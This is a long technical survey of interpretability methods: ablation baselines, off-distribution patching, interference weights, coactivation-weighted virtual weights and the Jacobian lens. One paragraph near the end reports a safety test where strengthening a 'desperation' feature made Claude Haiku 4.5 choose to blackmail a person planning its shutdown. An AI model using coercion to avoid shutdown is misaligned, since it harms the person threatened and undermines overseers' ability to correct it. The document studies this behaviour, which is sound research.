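Measuring a component's importance by replacing its activation requires choosing a replacement. The usual choices are zero, the component's mean activation over the data, its activation on a randomly drawn input (resampling), and its activation on a contrasting input chosen to differ in one respect. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose using gradient descent to search for the constant that changes the model's output least on average.

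These choices can give different results even for x1 in the three-input example. The part of f that involves x1 is 0 when x1 = 0 and 1 when x1 = 2.

| Replacement for x1 | Value | Mean squared change in output |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0.5 |
| Mean | 1 | 0.5 |
| Random example | 0 or 2 | 0.5 |
| Contrasting example | 2 for 0, and 0 for 2 | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The mean is a poor replacement for missing information, as it was a poor baseline for integrated gradients. The optimal constant produces an output halfway between the two real ones, but x1 is never 0.5 in the data. The constant's score of 0.25 equals the variance x1 contributes, and resampling gives twice that, as in Sobol's formula.

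Li and Janson argue that a replacement can harm a model in two ways. It removes information about the input, which is the effect one wants to measure. It can also insert false information, making the model treat the input as a different one or combining contradictory signals. They call this second effect spoofing. No replacement chosen without regard to the input can do less harm than the optimal constant, because a random replacement does the average harm of the constants it draws from. Any harm beyond that of the optimal constant must therefore come from spoofing.

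For the median attention head or block of units in GPT-2 on the name task, replacing it with the optimal constant moved the model's predictions 11% as far as replacing it with zero, 18% as far as resampling it and 33% as far as replacing it with the mean. Most of the importance that the other three methods assign to a typical component may therefore be spoofing. The optimal constant's ranking of components also correlated best with the ranking from contrasting prompts, at 0.91, compared with 0.83 for the mean and 0.59 for zero.

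Li and Janson also used the method to find where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. They hid the subject of prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" and then restored the original activations of five neighbouring attention layers at the last word. When they hid the subject with an optimal constant, restoring layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6% of the lost probability. With random noise, restoring the best five layers recovered 20.2%, and more of the effect was spread over other layers. The optimal constant concentrates the effect in fewer layers, but this doesn't show that it locates recall more accurately, because nobody knows the true location.

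In the benchmark of Mueller and colleagues, attribution patching on GPT-2's name task scored 0.03 with contrasting prompts, 0.29 with means and 0.30 with optimal constants (lower is better). This comparison favours contrasting prompts because the test of each circuit also uses them. On the network with a known circuit, contrasting prompts did worst, scoring 0.73 compared with 0.78 for means and 0.77 for optimal constants (higher is better).

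### Activations that never occur together

Some researchers prefer replacement values from another input because the component does take such values. But a value that is realistic by itself may be unrealistic alongside the activations that stay in place. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple proof in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose two activations always lie within a circle of radius r around the origin. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) are both allowed, but taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (r, r), which is outside the circle at a distance of 1.41·r from the origin. With enough patches, this happens for any shape except a box aligned with the axes. The researchers also found that three common kinds of intervention all moved activations in language models away from their natural distribution.

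Such a move is harmless if later layers ignore it. To see how it can mislead, let h be the activation of the internal unit in the three-input example, and add another unit that depends on both h and x1:

f = x1 − h + 10·x2 + 100·ReLU(h − x1 − 0.5)

In the data, h is 0 when x1 = 0 and 1 when x1 = 2, so the added unit is always off. Copying h = 1 into a run with x1 = 0 turns the unit on, and the output rises by 49. Attribution patching predicts a fall of 1, because the gradient through the inactive unit is zero. This estimate of the patch's effect is badly wrong, but it misses only a purely theoretical sensitivity, so disagreement with exact patching is not always a fault in the gradient. Even the fall of 1 comes from a combination of x1 and h that the network never produces.

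Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted units of this kind in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The units were inactive on every test prompt but could become active after an intervention. Liu and Chen switched them off to find which interventions had produced the expected answer only because of these units. On a task of choosing "he" or "she", two measures of how far the replaced activation lies from natural ones did worse than chance at identifying these cases in every model.

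Their own test examines the later layers instead. It restricts each later unit to its normal range when the model gives the same answer, and measures how much of the preference for that answer disappears. This worked well when the planted units pushed individual units out of range, but was much less reliable when only the combination of values was unnatural, as in the circle example.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on units outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did when one method was used on the verb task. This method searches for a direction that changes the answer, and Liu and Chen had barred it from using the directions most likely to carry the real signal. Ordinary patching is probably safer than this search, because it does not choose replacement values by whether they change the answer. But the 0.8% may be too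 low, because it does not count interventions that depended on unnatural combinations of normal values.

### One pair of prompts or many

A large effect on one pair of prompts shows only that, with everything else as it was in the first run, the difference between these two activations changes the score by this amount. An important component can still have a small effect if later components compensate for the replacement, or if its activations are similar on both prompts. For example, a head that recognises that the next word should be a country would have similar activations for Barcelona and Beijing, so swapping them would change little. Mueller and colleagues therefore consider the contrasting prompt part of the definition of the task. If that prompt replaces a name with a random one, the experiment tests the component's role in preferring the right name to a random one, rather than in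 producing the right name in general.

Averaging over many pairs shows whether an effect recurs, but the result depends on how often each kind of pair occurs. Kramár and colleagues define a component's importance as the absolute value of its average effect, so positive and negative effects cancel, as they do in a signed average of gradients. A component that matters for only one name also gets a low score. In their attribution estimates, they average absolute values instead, so effects from different pairs don't cancel.

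Averaging over many prompt pairs corrects some of the errors of attribution patching. Kramár and colleagues found their second correction less useful in this setting because the cancellation between paths depends heavily on the particular prompts. Other errors remain after averaging. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that four components accounted for 80% of the error in GPT-2, and that a component's error on some prompts predicted its error on others.

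Zhang and colleagues corrected for such errors in advance by patching some components exactly on a few prompts and adding each one's average error to its later estimates. For factual recall, this reduced the error of average effects by 75% to 79% in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. On the name task, however, it increased the error by 52% in one of the models, probably because the components they had measured were unrepresentative.

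Averaging over more prompts makes the estimate more precise, but it does not make the patched states more realistic. If copying an activation creates an unnatural combination on every pair of prompts, the average still measures the network's response to unnatural combinations.

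## Connections between features that the data never use

Whether an unnatural combination of activations changes the output depends on how those activations connect to later parts of the network. Language models have enormous numbers of connections between features that are never active together. Researchers can find these connections without running the model by multiplying the matrices that lie between two features. The result is the features' virtual weight, a direct linear connection between them.

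### More features than dimensions

To obtain features, researchers often train a transcoder, which imitates a layer's block of ordinary units using many more units of its own, only a few of them active at any time. These units are the features. Each one has a decoder vector d, which it writes to the residual stream when it is active, and an encoder vector e, which determines what it reads from the stream. If feature i has activation a_i, it adds a_i·d_i to the stream. A later feature j multiplies each entry of the stream by the matching entry of e_j and adds up the products. It therefore receives a_i·V_ij from feature i, where

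V_ij = d_i · e_j

is the virtual weight. Ameisen and colleagues use transcoders whose features write to several layers, so for them d_i is the sum of the decoder vectors for all the layers between i and j.

The virtual weights between unrelated features could all be zero if every feature had a direction at right angles to all the others. But a residual stream with 256 dimensions has room for only 256 such directions, and models represent many more features than that. If 4,096 vectors of length 1 point in random directions in 256 dimensions, the inner product of two of them is typically about 0.06 in size, and the largest among all 8.4 million pairs is about 0.3.

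Training also affects which pairs have large connections. Suppose three features share a stream with two dimensions, and the network only has to copy each feature's value to the next layer. It can give the features directions 120 degrees apart and use the same vectors for reading and writing. Each feature then has a virtual weight of 1 to its own copy and −0.5 to the other two copies. If the first feature has value 1 and the others are inactive, the copies receive 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which a ReLU turns into the correct values of 1, 0 and 0. If the first two features both have value 1, each of their copies receives only 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If the features never occur together, the negative weights cause no errors, so reducing them would not lower the training loss.

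In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) observed such connections in a small trained network. Their data contained two sets of 100 features, and each example activated two features from the same set, so features from different sets never occurred together. The weights between the sets still varied more than those within a set, and some were very large and negative.

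These connections are called interference weights. Olah and colleagues consider two definitions. Under the first, interference is the difference between the observed weights and the weights the network would have with enough room for every feature. Under the second, a weight is interference if removing it would not increase the network's error. The second definition is easier to test, but it involves a change that training could not make. In the example with three features, no choice of two-dimensional vectors changes one of the −0.5 weights to zero while leaving the other eight weights unchanged.

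### A possible influence

A virtual weight is also a derivative. Ameisen and colleagues describe it as the rate at which feature j's summed input changes with feature i's activation when the nonlinear steps are held constant. It covers only the direct route through the residual stream, but feature i can also affect feature j through attention and other features. Effects along different routes can cancel, as they did in the expanded weights of the image classifier InceptionV1.

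The activations of i and j don't appear in the formula for V_ij, so the virtual weight is the same for every text. This makes it attractive as a description of the whole model, but it measures only the influence i could have on j. If i is inactive, it contributes nothing to j. If i is active but the sum at j stays below j's threshold with or without i's contribution, j outputs zero.

In an 18-layer language model, Ameisen and colleagues looked at the strongest virtual weights of a feature that promotes names of games. Some connected it to related features, such as one for ultimate frisbee, but many connected it to features with no clear relation to games.

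### Weighting connections by coactivation

One remedy is to multiply each virtual weight by a statistic that measures how often the two features are active together. Ameisen and colleagues give two versions. The first, expected residual attribution (ERA), is

ERA_ij = V_ij · mean of [a_i · 1(a_j > 0)]

where 1(a_j > 0) is 1 if feature j is active and 0 if it is not. This amounts to gradient times input, averaged over the data. Along the direct route, the derivative of a_j with respect to a_i is V_ij when j is active and zero when it is not.

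The second version, target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA), is

TWERA_ij = V_ij · mean of (a_i · a_j) / mean of a_j

It gives more weight to tokens on which j is strongly active, because weak activations often respond to a mixture of unrelated concepts.

To see how these differ from the raw weight, suppose a source feature is active on 100 of 1,000 tokens and connects to three targets, p, q and r. Suppose also that every active feature has an activation of 1.

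| Target | Virtual weight | Tokens on which the target is active | Of these, tokens shared with the source | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 5 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| q | 0.2 | 100 | 90 | 0.018 | 0.18 |
| r | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.001 | 1 |

The raw weight ranks p first, although the source and p are never active together. ERA ranks q first because the source contributes to q on 90 tokens. TWERA ranks r first because the source is active whenever r is, although r is active only once. ERA is useful for finding what the source usually affects, and TWERA for finding what a target depends on when it is active.

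Both statistics can still mislead. Ameisen and colleagues found that many tiny virtual weights had high TWERA values, so TWERA did more than remove large unused connections, and its ranking depended heavily on which features occur together. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) point out in *Circuit Insights* that this makes the result sensitive to the choice of texts. An average over the data can credit an input merely because it occurs with another, as the covariance did with x3 in the three-input example. Coactivation weighting has a milder form of this problem, because a virtual weight of exactly zero always gives a score of zero.

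Inhibition is a more serious problem. Suppose the weight from the source to p is −5 instead of 5, and p receives 3 from its other inputs on half of the tokens where the source is active. On those 50 tokens, the total is −2, so p stays off, but it would be active without the connection. ERA and TWERA are still zero because the two features are never active together. This is partly because the connection keeps p off, so a lack of coactivation does not prove that a connection is unused on the data.

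Ranking by TWERA produced many more recognisable connections for the feature that promotes names of games, and it kept the ultimate frisbee feature. Ameisen and colleagues also had success with the simpler approach of studying only features that are active on a narrow task. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept the features active on at least ten. Most of the raw virtual weights between these features then made sense. For example, features for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 directly promoted answers ending in 5.

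### Networks with known connections

Testing such rankings requires knowing which connections matter. Olah and colleagues generated data from a known formula with 128 inputs and 128 outputs, in which most inputs had no effect on most outputs. They trained a network to reproduce the formula through a bottleneck of 16 dimensions. The useful weights and the interference weights overlapped in size, so no size cutoff could separate them.

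A simpler network that only had to copy its inputs was trained twice, with different random seeds. The useful weights were large and positive both times, while the interference weights from one run were unrelated to those from the other. Gradients vary in a similar way between image classifiers that differ only in their starting weights.

*Matryoshka attribution* replicates the experiment with the known formula, with one matrix held fixed during training. Expected gradients, computed for the virtual weights instead of the inputs, recovered the connections in the formula far better than raw weights, ERA or TWERA. The paper's own learned ranking gave the best results when the researchers kept the top-ranked weights and removed all the others at once. ERA and TWERA probably do worse because they measure only how much an output receives through a connection, not whether the connection makes the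 output more accurate.

### A language model with one layer

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026), Turner, Wu and Batson looked for interference in a real but very small language model. The model has one layer, a residual stream with 256 dimensions, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and 2.9 million parameters. They trained it on about 98 million tokens of English text and code. It has no normalisation layers, so each path between features is a fixed product of matrices.

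Turner and colleagues trained a transcoder with 4,096 features and wrote out every virtual weight between tokens, positions, features and logits. Some connect a token directly to a logit or a feature, some run through one of the four attention heads, and others determine where the heads attend. There are about 331 million virtual weights, over 100 times the number of parameters in the original model. With a correction for the transcoder's errors, the expanded model gives exactly the same outputs as the original.

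The training data include capitalised titles of academic papers, and the model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after the token "IN". However, the largest direct weight from "IN" to any logit is to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. The direct path as a whole gives its highest score to " Mrs", the attention path to "ely" and the transcoder path to "ATION". The model still predicts "E" because all three paths give "E" a fairly high score.

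This is unusually clear evidence of interference. "IN" and "utions" are entries in the model's own vocabulary, so the connection between them does not depend on the transcoder. An odd connection between two features is harder to interpret, because features can be poor descriptions of a model and researchers may only have misunderstood one of them.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

For every virtual weight, Turner and colleagues ask how much it changes the model's predictions and whether the change improves them. They call the size of the change the weight's effectiveness:

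effectiveness = ½ · mean of Var_p(a)

Here a is the list of the weight's contributions to all the logits. Var_p is the variance of these contributions across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by the probability p that the model gives it. A weight that raised every logit equally would have zero effectiveness, which is correct because the probabilities would not change. The formula comes from the Fisher information, which describes how sensitive a probability distribution is to small changes in the numbers that determine it. The formula approximates the difference between the predictions with and without the weight, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

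If a weight w affects only one logit, and its source has activation s, the formula becomes

effectiveness = ½ · w² · mean of [s² · p · (1 − p)]

where p is now the probability of that one token. Suppose s is 1. A weight of 3 to a token with a probability of 0.00001 has an effectiveness of 0.000045, while a weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 0.3 has an effectiveness of 0.105. The smaller weight is over 2,000 times as effective, because the larger one promotes a token that the rest of the model has practically ruled out.

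For weights that lead to features, Turner and colleagues recompute the feature's activation without the weight instead of using a derivative. This lets the measure detect inhibition that ERA and TWERA miss, such as a connection that keeps a feature switched off. The researchers calculated the effectiveness of all 331 million weights over about 537 million tokens.

Helpfulness is the average increase in the model's loss when one removes the weight. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, in units called nats. For a weight to a single logit, removal changes the loss on one token by exactly

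log(1 − p·(1 − e^(−s·w))) + s·w if that token is correct

and by the first term alone if it is not. With w = 1, s = 1 and p = 0.3, removing the weight raises the loss by 0.79 nats when the token is correct and lowers it by 0.21 when it is not. The weight is therefore helpful if the token is correct more than 21% of the time. A positive weight to a token that is never correct makes the loss worse every time its source is active, so the weight from "IN" to "utions" is harmful.

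The harm is small, because this weight is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". Those weights all lead to plausible capital letters and word endings, with "T" ranked first and "E" second.

A harmful weight differs from an unused one because it affects how the model behaves on the data. The weight from "IN" to "utions" slightly changes the probabilities whenever "IN" appears in real text, even though nothing in the data taught the model this connection. It probably exists because millions of other connections share the same 256 dimensions. An unused weight connects two features that are never active together and would not affect each other anyway, so the sensitivity is purely theoretical.

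### Where raw weights work and where they fail

Large virtual weights are often useful. For example, Turner and colleagues describe a feature for Chinese text whose largest positive weights promote the Chinese full stop and the bytes that begin Chinese characters. Its strongest negative weights suppress tokens in the Latin alphabet, such as " European". Sorting these weights by effectiveness instead of size barely changes their order.

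Another feature responds mainly to the ends of words in French and other European languages, but its largest weights promote tokens in Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moves these weights down the list but does not remove all the interference, because some of the remaining weights are both effective and harmful.

In a third case, the raw weights suggest the wrong mechanism. The feature is active on line breaks in computer code, but its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, as if it depended on where a line break occurs. Positions also affect the feature through attention, and the two effects almost cancel. Their sum is roughly constant and never exceeds about 30% of what the feature needs to become active. The negative weights from spaces and similar tokens have the most effect. In code, attention supplies a similar positive input at line breaks and at spaces, and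 these negative weights keep the feature off at the spaces.

To find out how common such cases are, Turner and colleagues measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights from across the range of effectiveness. The least effective weights had almost no effect on the loss. Helpful and harmful weights were mixed in the middle of the range, but the most effective weights were all helpful. Within each group of weights, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Raw weight size separated helpful from harmful weights less consistently.

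### How many connections remain

If most virtual weights were interference, removing them might leave a network small enough to interpret. Turner and colleagues removed the least effective weights first and measured the loss on new text.

| Weights removed | Weights left | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.01 |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.07 |

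The complete model has a loss of 3.38 nats, compared with 8.32 for guessing every token with equal probability. Removing 85% of the weights loses less than 2% of this improvement. Removing the smallest weights instead of the least effective ones did far more damage. But the remaining 50 million weights are still about 17 times as many as the original model's parameters. Removing 99% of the weights, which leaves about as many as the original model has parameters, seriously harmed the predictions.

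A better measure than effectiveness would probably not help much. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average. If we count only those whose effect was statistically clear, the share is still tens of percent, which implies tens of millions of helpful weights in the whole model. Turner and colleagues conclude that the model is still dense when described in terms of these tokens and features.

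But many of the helpful weights contribute very little. In the sample, the most helpful 2.4% of all weights provided 90% of the total helpfulness, and 13.6% provided 99%. If the same held for the whole model, about 8 million weights would account for most of what the connections contribute. This estimate adds up the effects of removing weights one at a time, so it may not predict the effect of removing hundreds of millions together.

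Turner and colleagues think a different set of units would help more than a better score. For instance, the model may have learned that tokens that end words come before tokens that begin new ones. This rule takes a huge number of helpful connections between individual tokens, but it might take only one between two groups of tokens. They acknowledge that some of their transcoder's features respond to several unrelated things. The model's loss was still falling when training stopped, so a fully trained model might have a different share of helpful weights.

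Calculating helpfulness for every weight took too much computation even for this model, and the researchers do not expect either measure to scale well to the largest models. ERA and TWERA may remain the practical choice for those. Turner and colleagues found that effectiveness and a modified form of expected attribution gave similar values.

### Describing features from weights alone

Some researchers try to work out what features do from the weights alone, without collecting texts that activate them. Golimblevskaia and colleagues introduced one such method, WeightLens, which looks for tokens and earlier features with exceptionally large virtual weights to each feature. It then runs the model on the candidate tokens and keeps only those that activate the feature. Without this check, a researcher relying on the largest weights would wrongly conclude that "utions" often follows "IN".

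WeightLens found a description that passed this check for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. In the Gemma and Llama models, it found them least often in the middle layers, where many features depend on context rather than a single token. In layer 21 of Gemma, its descriptions scored 0.71 for clarity, which measures whether text written from a description activates the feature. Two methods that use activating texts scored 0.50 and 0.53. On a measure of whether the feature responds only to the concept described, those methods scored 0.73 and 0.74 and WeightLens scored 0.65, perhaps because weights to single tokens miss the effects of context.

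Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, studied features from sparse autoencoders, which resemble transcoders but reconstruct a set of activations instead of imitating a block of units. They multiplied each feature's decoder vector by the matrix that turns the residual stream into logits. They counted a feature as meaningful if the ten tokens it promoted most were similar in spelling and meaning and its influence was concentrated on few tokens. On average across layers, about a quarter of the features in two Gemma-2 models met these conditions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share rose from almost zero in the first layers to over 50% in the last. These percentages depend on Liu and Deng's cutoffs, but the pattern across layers changed little when they varied them.

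They then tested whether the weights predicted real effects. For each of 100 meaningful features per layer, they took the text that activated it most strongly, set the feature to zero, and measured the change in the logit of the token it promoted most strongly. As a control, they removed another feature that was active at the same place and wrote a vector of similar length. Across 16 sets of tests, the meaningful feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs. Its median effect was between 0.8 and 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the control.

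Virtual weights can therefore predict effects well when the source feature is active. But the test used texts chosen to activate each feature as strongly as possible, so it does not measure how often the feature has such an effect. An effect on a token's logit may also matter little if that token is very unlikely to come next.

Liu and Deng also used weights to study attention. They calculated how strongly each feature, when active at one position, would direct attention to a position where another feature is active. The calculation covers every pair of features, including pairs that may never occur in the same text. Removing the features it identified as specialised changed attention on real texts. The median effect was at least 43 times that of a matched control for features that determine where a position attends, and at least 9 times for features that attract attention.

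### Predicting which features will steer a model

Steering means changing a feature's activation while the model runs in order to change the model's output. In tests by Golimblevskaia and colleagues, neither weights nor activating texts gave descriptions that matched the effects of steering well. On a scale from 0 to 1, every method scored 0.05 or less for whether steering a feature moved the output towards the concept in its description.

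In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner tested whether a feature's connections to later features give better predictions. They begin with two features that are active when a model answers a question about the colour of grass. Both respond to texts about green and promote tokens related to green, but suppressing one changes the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other has no effect.

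The later features with the highest TWERA values explain the difference. The feature that affected the answer connects to features for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green". The other feature connects to features for hexadecimal colour codes, which specify colours on web pages. When the researchers asked for the code for green, suppressing this second feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

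The researchers then made ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which changed the answer to a given question. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to change the answer. The score is 0 if the correct feature comes first and 1 if it comes last, so random guessing would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average score (lower is better) |
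|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| These texts and the tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| These texts and its later features, ranked by TWERA | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With the texts alone, the rankings were barely better than guessing. Adding the later features helped more than adding the promoted tokens, but the improvement was modest. In a group of four, a score of 0.355 means the correct feature had an average rank of about 2.1, compared with 2.5 for guessing. Ten groups are also too few to be confident about differences of this size.

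The experiment did not include later features ranked by raw virtual weight, so we cannot tell how much coactivation weighting contributed. But the two features for green suggest why the weighting could help. Both are active when the model answers the question about grass, and only their connections show that one affects the naming of colours and the other affects colour codes.

Goel and colleagues also used the method in a safety test in which an AI assistant learns that someone plans to shut it down and has an opportunity to blackmail that person. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally refuses. Of several features related to desperation, only one had connections suggesting that it was involved in acting on desperation rather than describing it. Strengthening that feature made the model choose blackmail, while strengthening the others did not. The result comes from a single scenario, and strengthening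 a feature can push the model into a state that it would not reach by itself. The test therefore shows that the feature can cause blackmail, but not how often it does so in ordinary use.

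## Averaged Jacobians as a readout of a language model

The derivative of a language model's final state with respect to an earlier activation covers every route between them, unlike a virtual weight, but it varies from text to text. Averaging it over many texts gives one matrix per layer, which researchers can use to turn an activation into a list of words. Wes Gurnee, Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method, called the Jacobian lens, in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

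### From derivatives to words

Building and using a lens for one layer takes five steps:

1. Run the model on a text and store the layer's residual stream, h, at every position.
2. For each position t, compute the Jacobian of the final residual stream with respect to h at t. Do this for the final stream at t and at every later position t′. (Earlier positions don't depend on h at t, because the model processes text from left to right.)
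3. Average these Jacobians over pairs of positions and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, which resemble the model's training data. The result is a single matrix, J.
4. Multiply the activation of interest by J.
5. Apply the model's usual final steps to get a score for every token, and list the tokens with the highest scores.

In symbols,

J = mean of ∂h_final(t′)/∂h(t) over texts and positions with t′ ≥ t

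lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J·h))

where norm is the model's final normalisation and W_U is the matrix that turns the residual stream into logits. Each row of W_U·J belongs to one token and is that token's lens vector. Apart from the normalisation, a token's score is the inner product of its lens vector with the activation.

Computing the Jacobians takes one backward pass per text for each entry of the residual stream vector, or 1,024 passes per text for GPT-2 medium. Each pass starts from one entry of the final state at all positions at once, so it gives the sum of the effects on the current and later positions, as *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) notes in applying the lens to a different kind of language model. For texts of equal length, this sum differs from the average only by a constant factor, which the normalisation removes. The same passes give the Jacobians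 for all layers.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the readouts from the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 contain "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

### Why average over many texts

According to Gurnee and colleagues, the Jacobian for a single text mixes the model's general tendency to express a concept with the particular way it uses the concept in that text. In a question about a spider's legs, strengthening the spider component of an activation may raise the logits for both "spider" and "eight". In most other texts, it would raise only the logit for "spider", and averaging the Jacobians over texts keeps this shared effect.

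Hernandez and colleagues had averaged Jacobians earlier, in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023), but over examples of a single relation. Their map for each relation applies the mean Jacobian and adds a constant term. For example, the map for the instrument a musician plays turns the activation for "Miles Davis" into "trumpet". *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) found that the mean Jacobian alone worked nearly as well for relations between word forms. Each of these maps captures one particular use of an activation, which the Jacobian lens is meant to average out.

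Almost none of the 128,000 positions in the 1,000 texts have anything to do with spiders. The lens vector for "spider" is an average over these positions, so it mostly measures what would happen if the model very faintly represented a spider where spiders were irrelevant. Only separate tests can show whether the vector predicts what the model does when a spider is relevant.

### Three linear maps

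The Jacobian lens has two predecessors. The logit lens applies the model's final steps to an earlier activation, which amounts to replacing J with the identity matrix. This works if the earlier layer represents concepts in the same directions as the last one. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) introduced the tuned lens in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. They trained a linear map and a constant term for each layer to match the model's final predictions, and found the results more reliable than those of the logit lens.

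A small example shows how the three differ. Suppose an early layer represents "spider" with a number s, which is 2 at one position in a hundred and 0 elsewhere. Later layers copy s to the entry that determines the logit for "spider". They also add 4·ReLU(s − 1) to the entry for "eight", the number of legs a spider has. Both entries are zero in the early layer.

| Map | Weight of s for "spider" and "eight" | Scores when s = 2 |
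|---|---|---|
| Identity | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Fitted to the final values | 1 and 2 | 2 and 4 |
| Averaged derivative | 1 and 0.04 | 2 and 0.08 |

The identity misses "spider" because the early layer stores it in a different place. The fitted map predicts the final values perfectly, so it ranks "eight" first even though the model has not yet computed that answer. The averaged derivative ranks "spider" first because the lookup has a slope of 4 where s is 2 but a slope of zero at the other 99% of positions.

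*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited, gives a similar explanation. A fitted map predicts the model's final representation from its current one, so it includes whatever later layers usually compute. The derivative describes a change too small to trigger that further processing. In the example, however, the two differ only because spiders are rare. If s were 2 at half of the positions, the averaged derivative for "eight" would be 2, as in the fitted map.

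A least-squares fit would equal the averaged derivative if the activations were normally distributed, by Stein's lemma. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses this to interpret the Jacobian lens as an approximation to the best linear prediction of the model's later states. In Qwen3-8B, the error of this approximation shrank towards the last layers. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) objects that real activations are far from normally distributed, because a few values are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. The number s is also far from normally distributed, which is why its two weights for "eight" differ by a factor of 50.

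Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts for which they knew an intermediate concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. The Jacobian lens recovered these concepts best in every set. It did modestly better than the logit lens on two-step factual questions and passages that evoke an unnamed concept, and substantially better on arithmetic, poetry, misspellings and questions in other languages. The tuned lens did worst overall and recovered almost nothing in two of the sets.

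For a prompt about the colour of the fourth planet from the Sun, the top word in the Jacobian lens changed from "color" to "Mars" to "red" through the layers. The logit lens gave meaningless fragments until more than halfway through the model. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through, and "Mars" appeared only at lower ranks.

The tuned lens predicted the model's next token best, and the Jacobian lens did worst, behind even the logit lens through most of the network. Predicting the output is therefore a different goal from revealing the steps towards it. In the first third of the network, almost all of the tuned lens's advantage came from its constant term, which is the same for every activation and so contains no information about the input text.

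### Swapping concepts

Gurnee and colleagues swapped concepts to test whether the model uses the direction corresponding to a word in the readout, since the word's appearance alone does not prove this. For example, they asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Before it answered, they measured how much of the lens vectors for "soccer" and "rugby" its activations contained, and exchanged the two amounts. If the amounts were 3 and 0.5, they would become 0.5 and 3. The part of the activations at right angles to both vectors stayed the same. Across 14 categories, these swaps moved the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

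The lens vectors come from derivatives of the output, so we would expect them to affect what the model says. A better test is whether they matter more than other directions that represent the same concept. The researchers therefore made a concept vector without the lens, by recording the activation after "Tell me about" followed by the concept and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. They then split this vector into a combination of 16 lens vectors and a remainder. The combination typically accounted for only 6–7% of the concept vector's variance.

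They also tested questions with an unstated intermediate step, such as the one about the spider. For these, they averaged activations over prompts that imply the same concept in different ways, then split the average using 25 lens vectors.

| What they swapped | Naming an item: new item in the top five | Two-step questions: new answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| Part of the concept vector made of lens vectors | 59% | 61% |
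| Remainder of the concept vector | 5% | 28% |

Even the remainder's small effect came mostly through the lens vectors. When the researchers held the amounts of the relevant lens vectors at their original values, the remainder's success rate fell to zero in the naming task and to 6% on the two-step questions.

In the naming task, the researchers scaled all the changes to the same size. This helps the part made of lens vectors, which is about a quarter as long as the remainder before scaling. But in a related experiment, where the model had to report a concept they had inserted, the remainder rarely worked even at several times the strength.

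The two-step questions are more convincing, because the swapped word is not the answer. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. On a separate set of 50 questions, such swaps succeeded in 54% of trials in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by about 17% of the network's depth. If the vector for "spider" simply contained some of the vector for "8", both swaps should work at the same depth.

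These results show that a direction found with tiny changes can predict the effect of large ones. However, after a swap from France to China, the activation combines China's lens vector with a remainder that still represents France, a state the model would probably never reach on its own. As with patching, normally inactive units could cause the effect, but this is unlikely because the model gives the answer that fits the new concept, such as China's capital, language or continent.

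Success also varied with the kind of concept. In a test with 16 such questions, swaps changed the answer as intended in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of 48 with number words. The swaps tended to fail where the original concept was only weakly present in the lens.

A concept can also appear in the lens without affecting how the model does the task. When Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared about equally often whether the model had to name the language, name an author who wrote in it, or continue the passage. Swapping it for "French" changed the answers to the first two tasks, but the model still continued the passage in Spanish.

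### Variants and costs

The appendix compares several ways of building the lens. One variant holds the attention weights fixed while computing derivatives. Others measure effects on the last layer or the second-to-last, include only the current position or only later ones, or replace the mean over texts with the median. The results were fairly consistent. Measuring effects on the second-to-last layer, the default for Sonnet 4.5, recovered slightly more intermediate concepts, and fixing the attention weights could strengthen the effects of interventions.

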